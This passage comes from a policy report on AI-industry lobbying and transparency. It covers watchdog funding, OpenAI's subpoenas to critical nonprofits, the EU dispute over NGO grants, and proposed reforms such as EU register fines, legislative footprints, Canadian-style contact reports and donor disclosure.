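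4. In April 2025 it stopped accepting new users for the service that let other people's software fetch its data, according to Bellingcat. It still sells customised data.

The Sunlight Foundation closed in 2020. At its peak in 2013 it had more than 40 staff and $9 million in donations, according to The Bulwark's *Open-Government Nonprofits Are Dying Off Just When They’re Needed Most*. Before closing, the foundation handed several of its tools to other groups.

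| Loss | Where the gap stands now |
|---|---|
| Sunlight's tracker of lobbying for foreign interests | OpenSecrets still runs it, as Foreign Lobby Watch |
| Sunlight's data service on Congress | ProPublica took it over, then closed it to new users; the Library of Congress has offered an official service since 2022 |
| Free automatic access to OpenSecrets data | Still closed to newcomers as of the latest available guidance; the website remains free to read |
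| Ten OpenSecrets staff | OpenSecrets hired seven people in 2025 |
| Sunlight's campaigning for open government | No successor of the same size |

OpenSecrets' director, Hilary Braseth, blamed the layoffs on donors who preferred "to fund a partisan outcome rather than nonpartisan democratic infrastructure". The head of another open-government group gave the same explanation in The Bulwark and estimated that funding for such groups had fallen from $10–30 million a year to about a tenth of that. This estimate seems too low unless it leaves out groups that mainly publish data, because OpenSecrets alone received $4.4 million in 2025.

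OpenSecrets has partly recovered. Its income in 2025 exceeded its spending by about $0.9 million, although some of that money was meant for later years. It has also launched a paid version with better search and download tools. Paying customers make it less dependent on foundations, but a small campaign group may not be able to afford the tools that a lobbying firm can buy.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits

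In October 2025, NBC News reported that OpenAI's lawyers had sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company. At the time, OpenAI was defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who opposed its plan to restructure as a more conventional company.

One subpoena went to Encode, a campaign group that backed California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Nathan Calvin, its general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy delivered it to Calvin's home during dinner. The subpoena covered Calvin's private messages with state legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, received a demand for information on the group's funders and its contacts with journalists and congressional offices. Johnston later said insurers had refused to cover the group because of the dispute.

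OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side of the case. He said several groups began campaigning against OpenAI's restructuring after Musk sued, so the company wanted to know who funded them and whether they were coordinating with Musk. Encode and the Midas Project denied taking money from Musk.

OpenAI had a fair reason to ask about funding, and monitors ask the same question about think tanks that take tech money. But it also demanded messages to legislators about a state AI law, which had little to do with a lawsuit over OpenAI's structure. Public Citizen, which had criticised OpenAI but received no subpoena, called the demands intimidation, and Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that he was uneasy. Whatever OpenAI intended, answering a subpoena takes a far larger share of the budget at a group with two or three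 employees than at a large organisation.

### The dispute over EU money for NGOs

In Brussels the pressure comes from politicians. Since early 2025, members of the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) and groups to its right have accused the European Commission of paying environmental NGOs to lobby for the Commission's green laws. They argue, as the critical site Brussels Report puts it, that the Commission's job is to propose laws, so it should not spend taxpayers' money on getting them passed. In April 2025 the Commission acknowledged that the work programmes for some grants had included undue lobbying.

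The European Court of Auditors examined grants from 2021 to 2023. It found no clear evidence of corruption, misuse or undue lobbying, and no clear instruction from the Commission to lobby on its behalf, according to European Movement Ireland's *Civic space under attack in the European Parliament*. But it found that official information on the grants was unreliable, which partly supports the critics.

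In June 2025 the Parliament set up a working group to investigate. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, issued a statement welcoming scrutiny but objecting to singling out NGOs. Transparency International EU called for a boycott in *Rightwing European Parliament groups take Orbán-style NGO witch hunt to next level* (2025), and four groups of the left and centre did not take part.

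The working group examined 119 contracts and flagged 63 for "reputational risk". *Fondi Ue alle Ong, 41 milioni sotto esame* (Caccioppoli, 2026) put the money under review at €41 million. *EU Friday* (Mulder, 2026), a lobbying consultancy's newsletter, reports that the final report of November 2026 found no wrongdoing, no influence on legislation and no proof that the Commission had required anyone to lobby the Parliament. The EPP's Dirk Gotink, one of the report's two main drafters, had said in February that the aim was to establish "whether politically it is undesirable", not whether it was illegal. The EPP Group's announcement of the report, *No more parallel lobbying at taxpayers' expense* (2026), treats the practice as something to end.

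The boycott left the drafters with little opposition, so the 63 flags are weak evidence against the NGOs. The failure to find wrongdoing is stronger evidence in the NGOs' favour, because the drafters had strong reason to look for it. The remaining question is political, since public grants let groups without rich donors take part in debates that companies would otherwise dominate, but groups that depend on Commission money may also hesitate to criticise the Commission.

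The Parliament's votes on NGOs have gone both ways. In April 2025 one of its committees rejected several EPP amendments on NGO funding, Euronews reported. Giufrè (2026) reports in *Last week, the EPP did it again* that the EPP voted with far-right groups on an NGO file in late November 2026. A few days before Giufrè's article appeared, Katzemich (2026) of LobbyControl warned in *Defunding* that the threat to civil society had reached a new level.

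The groups that monitor AI lobbying would lose little if the EU cut its grants. Corporate Europe Observatory takes no EU money, and LobbyControl's accounts for 2025 list none. Transparency International EU has two Commission grants worth €245,562 for 2025 to 2027. They would cover about 8 percent of its yearly budget if it spreads them evenly over the three years.

### How the monitors' own views affect their work

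Most of these groups want stricter lobbying rules, and several also want stricter AI rules. The 2026 league table from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calls for "lobby firewalls" to protect digital rights from Big Tech. LobbyControl also lobbies, and its entry in Germany's lobbying register (Bundestag, 2026) includes a demand to cap donations to political parties at €50,000 per donor a year.

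A group that campaigns against corporate lobbying has a reason to highlight large numbers. That does not make the numbers wrong, and the two groups themselves reported that most of the errors they found in the register overstated spending. The monitors' views matter more when they decide what to count.

Two counts of AI lobbying in the United States show how much that decision matters, even without any sign of bias. An OpenSecrets analysis, republished in Truthout's *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying*, found 774 organisations with lobbyists working on AI in 2025, 423 percent more than in 2020. Public Citizen found 1,024, but an increase of only 225 percent. Its keywords included data centres and autonomous vehicles, which companies were already lobbying on in 2020, and this probably explains much of the difference. A campaigner could accurately cite either the larger total or the faster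 growth.

Outsiders can recheck much of this work:

- **LobbyFacts** publishes its code and lets users download search results, and the data behind the league table is online.
- **Integrity Watch** lets anyone download its datasets.
- **Public Citizen's count** rests on public reports, so others can repeat it with different keywords.
- **OpenSecrets' totals** also come from public reports, but its industry labels and corrections would take a long time to recreate.

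Without names, outsiders cannot recheck LobbyControl's claim about the supporters of Meta's open letter.

### Who watches lobbying by NGOs?

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl mostly monitor companies. In February 2025, when the dispute over grants began, Corporate Europe Observatory called a debate about NGO transparency alone "diversionary". That is a fair objection to politicians who examine only NGOs, but the two groups' league table covers only industry.

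Their databases are more even-handed. LobbyFacts includes every organisation in the EU register, Integrity Watch lists NGOs' meetings beside companies' meetings, and OpenSecrets counts advocacy groups too. Truthout reports that in 2025 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which lobbies on biased algorithms among many other subjects, spent $1.8 million on lobbying, against Microsoft's $10.1 million. Conservative groups also examine NGOs. The Capital Research Center in Washington runs InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles mainly left-leaning groups and their funders. Its political leanings are as clear as LobbyControl's, and its claims need the same checking.

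The total budgets that NGOs declare are not enough to rank their lobbying in Brussels reliably. LobbyFacts wants the EU to make every registrant declare its yearly lobbying costs, which would give the monitors' critics the figures for such a ranking.

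## Which reforms would close which gaps?

LobbyFacts proposes making every registrant declare its lobbying costs. The Commission, the Parliament and the Council could do this without a new law by amending their own agreement. Closing other gaps would take national laws, an act of Congress or voluntary action by 27 governments.

| Gap | Proposed fix | Who can adopt it | Main objection | Late 2026 |
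|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can fine a lobbyist for a false entry in the EU register | EU law with fines | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Unclear legal basis | Council delegations saw no need to revise the voluntary agreement in 2025 |
| Most Council negotiators publish no meetings | Public lists for every permanent representation | Each government | Negotiators need to trust one another | A few governments publish lists |
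| Think tanks in the EU register can leave out large donors | Name every donor above a fixed sum | The three EU institutions | Donors' privacy | Same thresholds as in 2021 |
| The Commission consults companies in closed workshops | Limits and records modelled on the tobacco rules | Commission | Officials need companies' knowledge | Commission is revising its consultation rules without such limits |
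| Nobody lists who shaped a draft law | Legislative footprint | Each institution or government | Workload, lawmakers' independence | Parliament's lead negotiators must list contributors |
| No EU law makes lobbyists for non-EU governments register | Directive with national registers | Parliament and Council | Stigma for NGOs | Council agreed its position on 2 December |
| US reports have no code for AI | AI issue code | Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House | Almost every client would tick it | No code |
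| US reports do not name the officials lobbied | Name and date of each contact | Congress | Cost | Not required |
| The White House hides its visitor logs | Publish them | The president, or Congress by law | Advisers need confidential advice | Closed since 2025 |
| US nonprofits can hide election donors | Name the original donor | Congress, or states for their own elections | Reprisals against donors | Not required in federal elections |

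### Could the EU fine lobbyists?

Countries with lobbying laws can punish lobbyists in ways that the EU register's secretariat cannot. Austria can fine professional lobbyists up to €60,000, and Canada can imprison offenders, as the European Court of Auditors noted. The EU treaties do not mention lobbying laws, so the Commission would have to base one on a more general power:

- **Article 295** lets the institutions make binding agreements with one another. The register rests on it, but it gives them no power to punish outsiders.
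- **Article 352** allows laws that the treaties' goals require but no other article covers. Every government must agree, so one could block the law. Parliament asked the Commission in 2014 to propose a mandatory register on this basis.
- **Article 114** allows laws that improve the EU's internal market, and a qualified majority of governments is enough. The Commission chose it for the directive on lobbying for non-EU governments.

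Article 114 looks like the easier route politically, but a law based on it might cover consultancies and leave out the companies that spend the most on lobbying. Consultancies sell lobbying as a service, which is a market the EU can regulate, while Meta's own staff in Brussels sell nothing when they lobby for Meta.

LobbyControl's petition *Jetzt Appell unterschreiben* (2024) calls for an independent authority "mit Biss" (with teeth). The auditors did not examine whether a law or an outside body would work better than the present agreement, so their criticism of the register is not evidence for either change. An authority would also need more staff than the secretariat has, because the power to fine would not help it find false entries.

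### What happened to the auditors' recommendations?

The agreement's review, due by July 2025, was the obvious chance to strengthen it. The main evidence that the register worked well came from the people who run it. The secretariat prepared an assessment from its own experience, and the board that oversees the register endorsed the result on 21 May. A month later, according to the Council of the EU, the member states' delegations took up the board's conclusion that the register remained suitable. The presidency added that the institutions could still make improvements within the existing framework.

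The auditors had made four recommendations with deadlines in 2025. The institutions carried out some of them without touching the agreement.

| Recommendation | Result |
|---|---|
| One definition of a meeting, and only registered lobbyists for directors and above | Commission and Parliament cover managers down to head of unit; the Council does not cover directors; no common definition |
| Publish unscheduled meetings where lobbying took place | Not in the Commission's or the Parliament's rules |
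| Check every registrant at least once in three years | Behind schedule |
| Better website, with links to meetings and full histories | Partly done: members' meetings and suspended entries now appear |

The reform in the first row has been the biggest success. Since a May 2025 decision, the Parliament's managers may meet only registered lobbyists, according to slides by Navarro and colleagues. The change took four years even though members had asked for such a rule for senior staff in 2021 by 645 votes to 5, with 49 abstentions, as HowTheyVote.eu's *Interinstitutional agreement on mandatory transparency register* records.

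Members did not impose the same limit on themselves. When Parliament approved the agreement, its co-negotiator Danuta Hübner stressed that members would keep their "free mandate", according to the European Parliament's *Parliament approves new rules for a common mandatory Transparency Register*. This means that voters elect members to use their own judgement, so nobody may instruct them whom to hear. The free mandate is a serious objection to banning meetings with unregistered groups, because a member should be able to talk to a residents' association that has never heard of the register. But it is compatible with requiring members to publish the meetings, as they already must.

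### Opening up the Council

ALTER-EU, a coalition that campaigned for lobbying rules, objected that the Council's planned position on the agreement was weaker than the Commission's proposal and would leave "the real lobbying" behind closed doors. The Council's legal argument that the EU cannot bind national offices in Brussels is still an obstacle to a common rule.

The agreement governing the EU Transparency Register lets any member state adopt its own rules for its permanent representation and have them published on the register's website. By September 2023, the member states had notified only their joint political promise, and only the European Economic and Social Committee had notified extra measures. A government that wanted to go further could cover its whole representation, as the Netherlands does, and give each organisation's EU register number, as Lithuania does.

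The Commission's experience suggests that publishing meetings adds only modest work, though officials may still object to it. Transparency International counted 27,523 published Commission meetings in about 17 months, and the rules cover more than 1,400 officials. That is at most 20 entries per official, or little more than one a month. The number of meetings per official is lower because the count lists each organisation at a meeting separately.

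Lists from Brussels would still not cover lobbying in national capitals. The Brussels Times, citing Parliament's figures, reported that only 16 of the 27 member states regulate lobbying in general. Spain's government approved the country's first lobbying rules in 2026 by royal decree-law (Giufrè 2026, *Spain got its first Lobbying Regulation*). Lists of ministries' meetings in France, Germany and Italy would probably be more useful to monitors than lists from ten small states, because large countries can block a law much more easily.

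### The directive on lobbying for non-EU governments

The EU is working on a new lobbying law, but it does not target companies that lobby for themselves. The Commission proposed it in December 2023 in its Defence of Democracy package. Parliament adopted its position by 392 votes to 88, with 133 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Establishing harmonised requirements in the internal market on transparency of interest representation*. The Council of the EU's *Transparency of interest representation* (2026) announced the governments' position on 2 December 2026. Parliament and the Council must now agree on a final text. Ireland, which holds the Council presidency, wants to start talks quickly, but Lithuania takes over in January and will probably lead most of them.

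The Commission's draft, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)637*, would work like this:

1. Anyone who sells lobbying services to a non-EU government must register in the EU country where they are established, at the latest when the work begins.
2. They receive a European registration number and must give the client's name and the yearly amount, which the register publishes in bands.
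3. They keep contracts and key messages with the client for four years after the work ends. An authority with reliable information about a breach can ask to see them.
4. A lobbyist can ask the authority to keep details out of the public register, for instance if publication would put someone at serious risk.

The draft treats a company as a foreign government's representative only if the authorities can attribute its actions to that government. Parliament would have them consider whether the government has decisive influence or ultimate control over the company. For lobbying on the AI Act, the results would be:

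| Who lobbies | Would the directive apply? |
|---|---|
| A Brussels consultancy that a non-EU government pays | Yes |
| A company that acts for the non-EU government controlling it | Yes, if the lobbying is linked to its business activity |
| A non-EU government's own diplomats | No |
| Google, Meta or OpenAI, lobbying for itself | No |

American companies and the Trump administration both want looser EU digital rules, but that shared aim does not make Meta's lobbying attributable to Washington. A company's campaign might be attributable if there were evidence that officials had directed it. A consultancy hired by the administration to campaign against the AI Act would have to register, but the American ambassador could make the same case to ministers without appearing in the new registers.

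The directive could still help monitors of AI lobbying indirectly. Every country would have to run a register, including those that have none, and could later open it to all lobbyists. Their usefulness will depend on the final text. According to The Brussels Times' *EU sets path for lobbying transparency, targets non-EU influence campaigns* (2026), the Council's version would have authorities link the registers through an EU system that public bodies use to exchange information. Parliament also wants a public website that searches all the registers at once, in every official EU language. Without it, a journalist would have to search the 27 registers one by one, as users of national registers do today.

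NGOs worry mostly about stigma. The Good Lobby (2024) argued that the Commission's draft ignored the deterrent effect of the registers and threatened privacy and freedom of association. It wanted the law to exclude project grants that don't fund specific lobbying. EPD (2024), a network of organisations that support democracy abroad, also objected to the administrative burden and the choice of legal instrument. The Balkan Civil Society Development Network's *Transparency without stigmatisation* warns that authorities in the Western Balkans and Turkey have already used transparency rules against NGOs, and could present the directive as EU support for "foreign agent" laws.

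Supporters in Parliament replied that registers would be factual and neutral, that nobody could be penalised merely for registering, and that groups would not have to disclose unrelated foreign funding. The Council added that any extra national rules must not arbitrarily restrict particular organisations. These are improvements, but the Council also removed the upper limits on penalties and let each government set the amounts. An NGO in a country with a hostile government would have to rely on national courts to decide whether a penalty was proportionate.

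### Naming think tanks' donors

The simplest fix for the EU register is to make every group name each donor above a fixed sum, such as €10,000, instead of tying disclosure to the donor's share of the budget. The institutions would also have to stop groups from avoiding the rule by declaring that they represent only their members.

The privacy objection is strongest for individuals. An exemption for people at serious risk, like the one in the directive on foreign lobbying, would let the register protect them without hiding Google's donations.

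The rules could instead require each company in the register to list its gifts to think tanks, NGOs and universities, with the amounts, so that small charities would have nothing extra to file. Monitors would find Apple's or Meta's gifts in one place, although they would still miss money that passed through an intermediary.

In the United States, a general donor disclosure rule for nonprofits would probably face the same objection that the Supreme Court raised to California's donor list requirement. Congress has narrower options, some of which don't need a new law. For example, Senate committees could ask witnesses to fill out the conflict-of-interest form that the House already uses.

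### The tobacco precedent

Some campaigners want to limit contact between officials and industry. Their model is Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which obliges countries to protect health policy from the tobacco industry's commercial interests. Guidelines from 2008 advise governments to meet the industry only when strictly necessary to regulate it, and in public where possible. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl propose similar "lobby firewalls" for digital policy.

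The guidelines are based on the premise that the tobacco industry's interests and public health can never be reconciled. Cigarettes harm people when used as intended, whereas AI systems have many uses, some of them beneficial, and officials who write rules for them need facts that only developers have. It would also be hard to define the AI industry, because machine makers, banks and hospitals all build or buy AI.

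The tobacco rules still allow necessary contact with industry, and their openness requirement would suit AI policy well. Under such a rule, the Commission would have had to publish the participants and minutes of its September 2025 workshops on the Digital Omnibus. Instead, it is moving away from openness. According to Kergueno and colleagues, its revised consultation rules would let a single commissioner decide on exemptions from consultation.

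The precedent also shows two weaknesses. In 2023, fifteen years after the guidelines, the European Ombudsman still found maladministration by the Commission because not all its departments published their contacts with the tobacco industry. The industry also found other channels. In 2017 Philip Morris International promised almost $1 billion over 12 years to the new Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, which the WHO urged governments not to work with. A firewall around AI officials would make donor disclosure more important, since companies would have more reason to speak through other organizations.

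### What existing legislative footprints reveal

Most text comparisons fail because outsiders can see a change but not who asked for it. A footprint is meant to solve this problem, and two existing versions show how much its success depends on the details.

In the Parliament, the member who leads work on a law has to attach a list of the lobbyists whose input went into the report. The list doesn't show what they asked for. Only the lead member has to provide one, so the lists would have missed most of the copied amendments to the EU's data protection law, which other members had proposed. Members draw up the lists on their own responsibility, so an empty one may mean that nobody had any influence or that the member thought no contribution was worth mentioning.

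Since June 2024, German ministries have had to state which lobbyists contributed significantly to a bill, but each ministry decides what counts as significant. The rule covers only German bills, so it did not apply to the paper on data protection that Germany sent to the Commission in October 2025, even though Google had written to the government about one of the paper's subjects two months earlier.

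A lobbyist who wants to stay off these lists can pass a request through a trade association or a member who has no leading role. A stronger footprint would cover every draft, including the Commission's, and attach the lobbying papers. Officials could publish most of them with little work, because companies send them as finished documents. Companies could ask to black out trade secrets. For example, the delay to the high-risk AI rules appeared between two leaked drafts in 2025, and a footprint for each draft should show whose papers arrived in the 18 days between them.

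### Canada's monthly reports as a test for Washington

Since 2008, Canada has required lobbyists to disclose details of their contacts with officials that are missing from US lobbying reports. By the 15th of each month, registered lobbyists must report the previous month's arranged conversations with ministers, their staff and the most senior civil servants, giving the date, the official's name and the subject. The requirement has also covered conversations with members of Parliament since 2010.

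The reports made it possible to count contacts as well as money. Nicolas Graham, William Carroll and David Chen used them in *Big Oil's Political Reach* (2019) and found 11,452 contacts between the fossil fuel industry and federal officials over seven years, more than six per working day. The reports also let them compare which officials the industry approached under two successive governments. American lobbying reports do not allow this kind of analysis.

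Canada's system has gaps. Lobbyists do not have to report emails, texts, chance encounters or policy conversations that an official initiates. The last exception is much like the EU's exemption for requested expertise. Companies' own lobbyists also do not have to register unless they spend enough time on lobbying. In January 2026 the lobbying commissioner cut that threshold from 32 hours to 8 hours in any four weeks by reinterpreting the existing law.

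We don't know how many conversations moved into texts and hallways, because the reports include only what lobbyists disclose. Two American episodes suggest that some would. In 2010 the New York Times reported that White House officials had met lobbyists hundreds of times in nearby coffee shops, and those meetings did not appear in the visitor logs. After Congress tightened the lobbying law in 2007, the number of registered lobbyists fell. OpenSecrets' predecessor later found that nearly half of those who had reported work in 2011 but none in 2012 were still with the same employer. Some may have stopped lobbying, but others probably continued without registering.

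If the US had a rule like Canada's, the public would know whether Anthropic's lobbying of the Commerce Department in 2026 came before or after the export controls. But if the department had asked for the talks, the Canadian rule might have exempted them from disclosure.

American law already requires some lobbyists to report their contacts with officials, although lobbyists object to the cost of a wider requirement. People who register as agents of foreign governments under the Foreign Agents Registration Act must report these contacts, including dates, twice a year. There is also no obvious constitutional barrier, since the Supreme Court upheld lobbying disclosure in 1954.

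### American bills and simpler fixes

The lobbying bills with bipartisan support have narrower aims. Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, reintroduced two in 2025. The Disclosing Foreign Influence in Lobbying Act would require lobbyists to name any foreign government that helps direct their work, even if it pays nothing. The Lobbying Disclosure Improvement Act would require them to state whether they rely on an exemption from the foreign agents law. The Senate passed an earlier version of the first bill in 2023, but the House did not. Neither bill would reveal which officials an American AI company meets. Any bill not enacted by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

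An AI issue code would be easier to introduce, because the two officers who receive lobbying reports keep the list of codes and could probably add one. Monitors would no longer have to argue over which keywords identify AI lobbying. The code would do little to improve spending estimates unless lobbyists also had to report their spending by code. The officers would need to define it narrowly, for example as rules on building, selling or using AI systems. Otherwise a company that lobbied on a hospital budget and mentioned AI software would use the code too.

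The gap in disclosure of election donors is the hardest to close politically. The DISCLOSE Act would make groups that spend on elections name donors who gave $10,000 or more, including when the money passes through another organisation. It passed the House in 2010 but fell one vote short of the 60 it needed in the Senate, where it failed again in 2022 on a 49 to 49 vote. Under such a law, Public First Action would have had to reveal who was behind much of the $24.3 million it gave its super PACs. But the bill lets donors stay unnamed if they forbid the use of their money in elections, so Anthropic's $40 million would have stayed undisclosed if the company had not announced it.

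Opponents of disclosure warn of reprisals, as the NAACP did in Alabama. But the Supreme Court has treated election spending differently, and in *Citizens United* eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure rules. Arizona went further than Congress in 2022, when 72 percent of voters backed making large campaign spenders trace money to its original source, but the law covers only Arizona's own campaigns.

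A president can reopen the visitor logs in a day, and the next can close them again, as has happened twice since 2017. Only a law would make publication permanent, and it would need exceptions for security and for sensitive visits, such as interviews with possible judges. Adding each visitor's employer would make it much easier to use the logs to track companies.

### What monitors can do without new laws

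Much of the existing data is hard to use because every database names companies differently. US lobbying reports, for instance, use separate numbers for clients and lobbying firms. Monitors could publish a free table that links each company's entries across the databases. The Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that financial regulators already use, would work for most large firms. NGOs often lack one, so the table would need a second identifier, such as the EU register number.

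The table would make joint EU–US records possible. Official US sites let software download lobbying and election reports for free, and LobbyFacts and Integrity Watch offer their European data. A first version might list the EU and US spending, published meetings and public position papers of 20 AI companies and associations. Readers would need to compare spending cautiously, because the top EU band has no upper limit and the EU and US define lobbying differently. Position papers would be easier to compare, and could show whether a company supports a duty in Brussels, such as reporting serious incidents, that it opposes in Washington or Sacramento.

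Monitors could also agree on one list of AI search terms, so that Public Citizen and OpenSecrets no longer publish such different growth rates for the same reports. They could save a dated copy of the official meeting lists every week, which would reveal entries that officials add late or change. Groups could also divide up requests for Council documents, asking for each paper on an AI law as soon as its title appears in the Austrian database. At the Council's average response time, answers would sometimes arrive while governments were still negotiating.
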